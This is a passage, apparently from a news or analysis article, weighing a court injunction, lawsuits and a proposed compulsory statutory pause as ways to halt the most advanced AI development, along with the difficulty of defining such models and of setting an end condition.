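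An injunction would bind the companies, which no accord has done. But a judge would have to decide which models count as the most advanced with few good measures, a problem that also troubles Kaplan and Pachocki, and weigh a future harm against products that people use every day. The suit could also make the companies more guarded. Subscribers have sued them for talking about slowing down, and nonprofits have sued them for warning of danger while continuing development, so their lawyers may now advise them to say less about both.

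Senator Bernie Sanders has pushed for a compulsory pause that would make the most advanced AI illegal. A statute would apply to every company in the country and settle the antitrust question. It would not apply to Chinese developers or models people have already downloaded, and it would need a condition for ending the pause. The 2023 letter proposed six months, and Amodei now speaks of a year or two, but neither period is tied to a result that would show when the pause could safely end.
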